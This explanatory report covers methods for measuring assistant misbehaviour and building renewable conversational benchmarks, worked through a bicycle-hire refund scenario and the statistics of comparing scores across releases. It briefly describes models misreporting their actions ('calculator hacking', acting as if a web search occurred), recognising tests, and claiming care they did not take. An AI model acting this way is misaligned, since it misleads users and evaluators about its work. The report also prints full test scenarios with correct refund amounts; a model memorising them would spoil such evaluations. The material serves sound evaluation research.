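3. Use judge models to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count known kinds.
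4. After release, compare the predicted rates with the rates in real use.

On all three measures of recognition, the rates for these simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. The conversations aren't interactive in the stricter sense, because each test ends after one reply. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their predictions in early experiments.

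The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models and tracked up to 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. For the types of banned content that OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also covers, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts.

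Overall, however, the method predicted exact rates for GPT-5.4 no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Tools are especially hard to reproduce, because an unreleased model can't safely change live systems. In a separate experiment with coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another language model simulated the tools. When that model had access to the original session, the code and records of earlier tool calls, a detector mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance.

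To protect privacy, the researchers included only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, except in the coding experiment. OpenAI may also train on these users' conversations, so it would need to keep the test conversations out of the new model's training data. The researchers left out temporary chats and business accounts, and software removed names and other identifying details. They also left out conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. The results therefore apply best to the remaining users, who may ask for different things than those left out.

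Outsiders can't repeat the test because they don't have the conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat as a substitute, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

A sample of ordinary conversations can also miss rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a random sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including it. Testers still need to invent scenarios for such failures, even though a model is more likely to recognise invented scenarios as tests.

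## How is a renewable conversational benchmark built, and how are its scores compared?

A renewable benchmark replaces its scenarios on a schedule, so a leak compromises only the release it came from. Its makers need a design they can reuse with new scenarios and a way to compare scores across releases.

### The refund scenario in full

The design starts with the claim the score should support. For the bicycle-hire refund, the claim could be that a model working for a small hire business finds out the facts that the business's refund rules depend on and then pays the right amount. The claim covers cooperative customers who don't volunteer the facts, but not customers who lie.

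The shop's rule so far, a full refund for a fault reported the same day, is easy to guess. To measure the effect of guessable rules in τ-bench, Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from the model's instructions. GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so it had mostly been relying on common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules are less intuitive, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

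The bicycle shop therefore gets some invented rules:

1. The shop refunds an early return only if the bicycle developed a fault and the customer reported it by phone the same day.
2. A puncture doesn't count as a fault.
3. The shop keeps 2 euros for each hour between the start of the hire and the call, and counts part of an hour as a whole one.
4. The customer must agree to the amount before the shop pays it.

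The customer hired the bicycle at 9:30 for 30 euros and rang at 11:00. That counts as two hours, so the shop keeps 4 euros and refunds 26.

| Part of the scenario | Content |
|---|---|
| Opening message | She brought the bicycle back early and wants her money back |
| Facts only the customer knows | The chain snapped, she rang the shop about it, and her phone number |
| Shop's records | Her hire, with its start time and price, and a log of six calls that day with only times and numbers |
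| Simulated user's instructions | Write short messages. Mention the chain only if asked what went wrong, the call only if asked about reporting it, and the number only if asked for it. Accept any refund offered. If refused, object once, then leave |
| Permitted actions | Send a message, look up a hire, read the call log or pay a refund, up to 20 actions in all |
| Outcome checks | The accounts show one refund of 26 euros for her hire, and no other record has changed |
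| Process check | She agreed to the amount before the model paid it |
| Retirement | Six months after first use, or as soon as there is evidence of a leak |

The makers set the scenarios' retirement date in advance because the first test of a commercial model sends the rules and the customer's replies to the model's provider. The choice of six months is a judgement, since a shorter period gives better protection but requires writing more scenarios.

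*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 507 business tasks with a similar layout. Each task has starting records, a goal, tools, a simulated user and hidden checks. The simulated user's opening request is separate from the facts it may disclose when asked. As in τ-bench, a conversation must pass every check, so a model that pays the 26 euros but also alters another customer's hire scores 0.

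*CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated businesses, lists the fields that the customer has to confirm before the system submits them. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for simulating users, separates what the simulated user initially wants from what she does if something goes wrong, so she is less likely to mention her second choice in her first message.

Li and colleagues reject tasks whose checks depend on the sequence of tool calls, because a model can reach the right result in several ways. The process check in the refund scenario does have to use the order of events, because the fourth rule is about order. The tester should report this check separately from the outcome checks, so that readers can see how often a model paid the right sum without asking.

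### Trials before release

The scorer needs testing first. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes a task generator that keeps a task only if the official scorer gives 1 to the reference solution and 0 to partial solutions and forbidden actions. For the refund, the makers would check that the scorer passes a correct conversation and fails those in which the model pays 30 euros, pays 26 euros twice or pays nothing.

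Next, two people who know all the facts work out the refund separately. If one of them charges for an hour and a half and gets 27 euros, the third rule needs clearer wording. Someone who hasn't seen the hidden facts then takes the model's place, with the same tools, to check that the task can be solved. Other people play the customer in a sample of conversations, because simulated users tend to be too easy to deal with.

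These checks are still needed after running a model on the tasks. Yao and colleagues ran τ-bench's tasks repeatedly, but still traced four of 40 failed GPT-4o conversations to typos or ambiguities in the customers' instructions. They also acknowledge that refining the tasks with a single model may have introduced some bias.

A trial without the conversation shows whether a model can guess the answer. The model gets the rules, the opening message and the tools, but the customer never replies, and it has to settle the claim anyway. If it assumes there was a fault and picks one of the six calls at random, it will choose hers one time in six. In 30 trials, that would produce about five correct refunds, and ten or more only about 2% of the time. If a model gets ten right, either the records give the answer away or the scenario has leaked. (The other five calls must all lead to different amounts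 from hers.)

The makers can repeat the trial with the conversation but without the rules. If the model still pays 26 euros, the rules were very likely in its training data, since the charge of 2 euros an hour is arbitrary.

### New facts, settings and rules

Each of the following changes produces a new scenario:

| What changes | Example | Correct refund |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 euros, hired at 9:30, snapped chain, rang at 11:00 | 26 euros |
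| Facts | 45 euros, hired at 10:00, failed brakes, rang at 14:20 | 35 euros |
| Facts | The original hire, but with a puncture | Nothing |
| Rules | The shop keeps 2 euros for each hour from the call until it closes at 18:00 | 16 euros |
| Setting | A boatyard refunds half of an 80-euro hire if low tide closed the customer's jetty, and she names the jetty only if asked | 40 euros |

The puncture case needs care because a model that does nothing would pass it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports the same problem in many of τ-bench's airline tasks. The rule change helps to detect leaks, because a model that pays 26 euros under the new rule may have learned the old one from a leaked copy.

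*τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models build customer-service agents, breaks each business's policy into single statements, such as one that gives the amount of a fee. People check that the statements cover the whole policy. The makers of a refund benchmark could do the same, then change one statement at a time and have software recalculate the answers.

Each release should also contain a similar mix of scenarios. *Know What You Don't Know* (2026), a method for generating training tasks, labels each task by the kind of request, the rule it focuses on, whether the model should fulfil or refuse it, and its difficulty. Easy tasks typically need two or three tool calls, medium ones four or five, and hard ones six or more. A benchmark could set a quota for each label. The number of tool calls is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. According to *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability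 in the Weights*, an official task in its benchmark involves about eight points of policy, and the difficulty comes more from how the rules combine than from any single rule.

Chen and colleagues propose six criteria for judging a benchmark that keeps changing:

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Correctness | How often the benchmark's answers match the true ones |
| Scalability | How much new material the method produces for its cost, relative to the size of the original |
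| Collision | The average share of items that two versions have in common |
| Stable complexity | How much the difficulty varies between versions |
| Diversity | How much new versions differ from the original and from each other |
| Interpretability | How easily people can follow and check the way the method makes its items |

If each release of a refund benchmark draws 100 scenarios at random from a pool of 1,000, two releases share ten on average, a collision rate of 10%. A pool of 10,000 reduces the rate to 1%. The rate covers only identical scenarios, so two releases could have a collision rate of zero and still use the same shop and the same rules. The makers should therefore also count the rules and settings that releases share.

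Stable complexity matters most for comparing scores. Chen and colleagues rated five benchmarks, including LiveBench, that were built from recent material, and found that four had no control over complexity.

### Why an 8-point fall may mean a harder draw

Suppose a model passes 60 of the 100 scenarios in a benchmark's spring release. The makers replace all 100 for the autumn release, and a newer model passes 52.

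A score of 60% on 100 scenarios has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 points. The difference between scores on two independent releases of that size has a standard error about √2 times as large, or 6.9 points. If the two models were equally good, their scores would still differ by at least 8 points about a quarter of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a real 8-point difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would require about 600 scenarios in each release.

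Part of the 8-point difference comes from which scenarios each release happens to include. Suppose half of all possible refund scenarios are easy and both models succeed on 90% of them, while the other half are hard and both succeed on 30%. A release with 45 hard scenarios out of 100 has an expected score of 63%, while one with 55 has an expected score of 57%. That accounts for 6 of the 8 points, and variation between runs could easily account for the other two.

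Running every scenario several times only partly helps. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of error:

standard error = √[(v + w/N) / M]

M is the number of scenarios, and N is the number of runs of each. v measures how much the true success rate varies between scenarios, and w is the average variance of a single run's result. In the example with easy and hard scenarios, v is 0.09 and w is 0.15. With 100 scenarios, the standard error is 4.9 points with one run of each and 3.5 with five. More runs of the same 100 scenarios can't bring it below 3.0.

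Treating repeated runs as new scenarios makes a score look far too precise. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but counting all 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

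Scenarios can also be related. If a release has ten shops with ten customers each, a model that misreads one shop's rules may fail with all ten of that shop's customers. With a correlation of 0.2 between results from the same shop, the standard error rises from 4.9 to 8.2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the standard error when questions are grouped this way, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to more than two models.

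Quotas reduce the noise from the draw. If every release had exactly 50 easy and 50 hard scenarios, the standard error of the difference would fall from 6.9 to 5.5 points. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the makers can't know exactly how hard a new scenario will be.

### How can scores from different releases be compared?

The most direct remedy is to run the old model on the new release. If it passes only 50 of the autumn scenarios, the newer model, which passed 52, is actually 2 points ahead.

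This comparison is also more precise, because both models face the same scenarios and tend to find the same ones hard. Suppose nine scenarios are passed only by the newer model and seven only by the old one. With n scenarios, of which a are passed only by one model and b only by the other, the standard error of the difference is:

standard error = √[a + b − (a − b)²/n] / n

Here that gives 4.0 points, compared with 7.1 if the two models had faced different scenarios. The tester still can't say which model is better, but the apparent 8-point decline has disappeared. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons generally, since they add precision without extra testing.

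Milletarì and Kundu report a real case in which pairing improved precision much more. They tested a Qwen model on the 98 retail tasks of ThinkingBox-Bench before and after reinforcement learning. Its success rate rose from 64.0% to 67.9%, and each figure had a standard error of about 4 points. If the scores had come from separate sets of tasks, the 3.9-point increase would have had a standard error of 5.9 points. Pairing the results by task reduced it to 0.8. Variation between runs alone would produce a standard error of about that size, so the 0.8 seems to apply to these 98 tasks rather than to retail tasks in general.

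The tester can use the old model's two scores to convert the newer model's score to the spring scale. Adding 10 points would work here, but it would turn a score of 95% into 105%. Log-odds avoid this problem. For a success rate p, the log-odds are ln[p / (1 − p)]:

1. The old model's log-odds were ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 in spring and ln(0.50/0.50) = 0 in autumn, so the autumn release is harder by 0.41.
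2. The newer model's log-odds in autumn are ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08.
3. Adding 0.41 gives 0.49, which converts back to a success rate of 1 / (1 + e^−0.49), or 62%.

The newer model's expected score on the spring release is therefore about 62%. The same adjustment turns 95% into 97%. Errors in the underlying scores carry over into the result, so the tester should run several old models, each more than once.

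Providers sometimes withdraw old models, which makes it impossible to test them on a new release of the benchmark. The benchmark's makers can prepare for that by keeping some private scenarios, called anchors, in both releases. Suppose two releases of 100 scenarios share 25 anchors, and the old model passes 15 of them in the spring release, as does a newer model in the next release. The old model also passes 45 of the other 75 scenarios, while the newer one passes 37 of their 75 replacements. The 8-point fall, from 60 to 52, comes entirely from the replaced scenarios, which suggests that the new ones are harder.

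However, that is weak evidence with only 25 anchors. If each model passes three anchors that the other fails, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 9.8 points. More anchors would help, but each anchor stays in use longer and goes to model providers more often than other scenarios, so it is more likely to leak.

Item response theory, which testing organisations developed for human exams, makes better use of the anchors. Its simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each scenario a difficulty d:

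probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − d))

A model whose ability equals the scenario's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is 1 higher succeeds 73% of the time. The log-odds adjustment above is a shortcut that treats all scenarios in a release as equally hard. The full method estimates each scenario's difficulty from many models' results and uses the anchors to put both releases on one scale. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a version that also estimates how sharply each question separates strong models from weak ones and the chance of guessing it correctly. A new benchmark with results from only ten models has too little data to estimate all these numbers well.

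A leaked anchor would make newer models seem better than they are, because they would pass it too easily. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses a check that could help. For each language, the study chooses as anchors the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varies least between languages. After using them to align the scales, it looks for other questions unusually hard or easy in that language. A benchmark's makers could adapt this check to find and drop anchors that have become unusually easy since the last release.

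*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) applies the idea to whole benchmarks by fitting a curve to each one and placing all models on a single scale of ability. This assumes that models rank in the same order on every benchmark, though an optional correction allows for exceptions. That assumption could fail in a refund benchmark. A model that asks good questions but makes arithmetic mistakes might do well in one release and badly in the next, depending on which skill the scenarios require.

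### Repeated success

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to measure how consistently a model succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that the model succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If a model has an 80% chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent, pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

For the same average success rate, pass^4 is higher when some scenarios are harder than others. Suppose the model always succeeds in half of the scenarios and 60% of the time in the rest. Its average is 80%, but pass^4 is (1 + 0.6⁴) / 2, or about 56%. If it always succeeds in 80% of the scenarios and never in the others, pass^4 is 80%.

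Testers therefore have to measure pass^k rather than calculate it from the average. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a scenario, the estimate for that scenario is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With eight successes in ten attempts, the estimate of pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%. Raising the observed 80% to the fourth power gives 41%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this shortcut overestimates on average because it can count the same successful attempt more than once.

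Test results show that tasks differ widely in difficulty. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of attempts at τ-bench's retail tasks, and its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was just under 25%. If the tasks were equally hard, it would have been about 2% (0.61^8). In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), models passed 19.3% of individual runs and every run in 13.8% of sequences of five, while equal difficulty would imply 0.03%. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) also reports that repeated runs systematically depart from this simple formula.

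Models with similar averages can differ greatly in consistency. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times:

| Model | Average success | Share of tasks passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi K3 trails Claude Opus 5 by 9 points on average but by 30 points on repeated success. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once but rarely solved the same task every time.

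Before each attempt, Li and colleagues reset the records and give the model a separate copy of the tools. Otherwise a refund from the first attempt might still be in the accounts during the second, and the attempts wouldn't be independent.

### What a report should include

The first of several principles that Xuan and colleagues propose for designing and reporting interactive evaluations is to specify the system and the evidence. For the refund benchmark, evaluators should name the model, its prompts, tools and memory, and the simulated user, and state which parts of the trajectory count towards the score. The harness can greatly affect the score, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, so evaluators should also state whether the score describes the model or the complete product.

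A report should also describe the test protocol, including how the benchmark's makers chose the starting records, what the model could see and do, how the customer behaved, when conversations ended and whether anything carried over between runs. For instance, raising the limit from 20 actions to 40 could raise scores without any change in the model.

Xuan and colleagues also want tests to include disruptions, to see whether a model can recover. In the refund scenario, the call log could fail to open the first time, or the customer could correct the phone number she gave. The evaluator should give credit for finding the right call afterwards, since a model can write that it is being careful when it isn't.

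Reports should give separate figures for outcomes, process and risk. For example, a report might show that a model paid the right refund in 60% of conversations, obtained the customer's agreement in 90% of those, and changed someone else's record in 2% of all conversations. A combined score would hide the last figure, which could matter most to the shop. Xuan and colleagues also recommend reporting how results vary between runs, users and starting conditions.

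Their last principle is to share software and record formats without making every benchmark alike. A common format for conversation logs would make audits easier. But if every benchmark used the same simulated customer, developers could tune their models to it.

### Secrecy and outside audit

Keeping scenarios private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but also harder for outsiders to find mistakes in them. Chen and colleagues point out that even withholding only the answers makes researchers depend on a central evaluator and limits their analysis of errors. Outside researchers were able to find faults in half of τ-bench's airline tasks because the tasks were public. A private benchmark with as many faults could mislead people for years.

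Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, any requirements left unstated in the tests, the steps taken against leakage and the remaining uncertainty. It would also include a separate score for any tasks that are cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants companies' internal benchmarks to meet the same standard. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, for example, gave a score of 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark but no results for other companies' models and no information about the tasks.

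The makers of a renewable benchmark can keep the current release private, let an independent auditor read the scenarios and conversation logs, and publish everything except the anchors when the release retires. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of each scenario file at the start. This short code changes if anyone alters the file, so outsiders can later confirm that the published scenarios are the ones that were used.

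Delayed publication means that outsiders find mistakes only after people have relied on the scores, and they can't check the anchors until those are retired too. Publishing a release also gives developers its rules and settings, so the next release needs new shops as well as new customers. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a benchmark that influences which models people buy, because permanent secrecy would require users to trust the makers, and immediate publication would let developers train on the scenarios from the first day.

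### When a fixed benchmark is better

A static question that includes the customer's whole story is enough to test only whether a model can apply refund rules to known facts. Static questions can also help explain failures in the conversations. If a model gets 95% of the static questions right but succeeds in only 60% of the conversations, most of its failures probably come from finding out the facts or using the tools.

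Fixed scenarios are also better for checking whether a software update has made a shop's own assistant worse. Running the same 100 conversations before and after the update avoids the noise from drawing new scenarios. It may not matter if the scenarios are old or public, as long as the underlying model stays the same, because any advantage from a leak would affect both results. If the update replaces the model, the shop also needs some new scenarios, since the new model may have trained on the old ones.
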